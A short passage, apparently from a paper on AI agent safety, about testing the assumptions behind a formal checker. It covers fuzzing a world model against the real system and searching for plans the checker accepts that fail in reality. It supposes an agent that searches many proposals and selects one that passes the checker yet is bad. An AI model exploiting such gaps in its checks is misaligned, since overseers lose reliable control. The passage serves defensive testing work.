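The easiest way to deal with the remaining assumptions is to test them. Tolmach and Klaus note that a formal model, once built, can serve as an executable reference for fuzzing. Testers could run the world model and the real system on the same actions and investigate every difference, much as the developers of the Python interpreter compared it with CPython. They could also have a second agent search, in a safe environment, for plans that the checker accepts but that fail in reality, since the first agent might find such plans by accident.

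The amount of searching matters as much as the method. If one accepted proposal in a million is bad, a test of 100,000 random proposals has less than a 10% chance of finding one. An agent that later considers ten million proposals will almost certainly find one, and may well choose it. Testers therefore have to search at least as hard as the agent will, and repeat the search whenever the agent gets a better model for making proposals.
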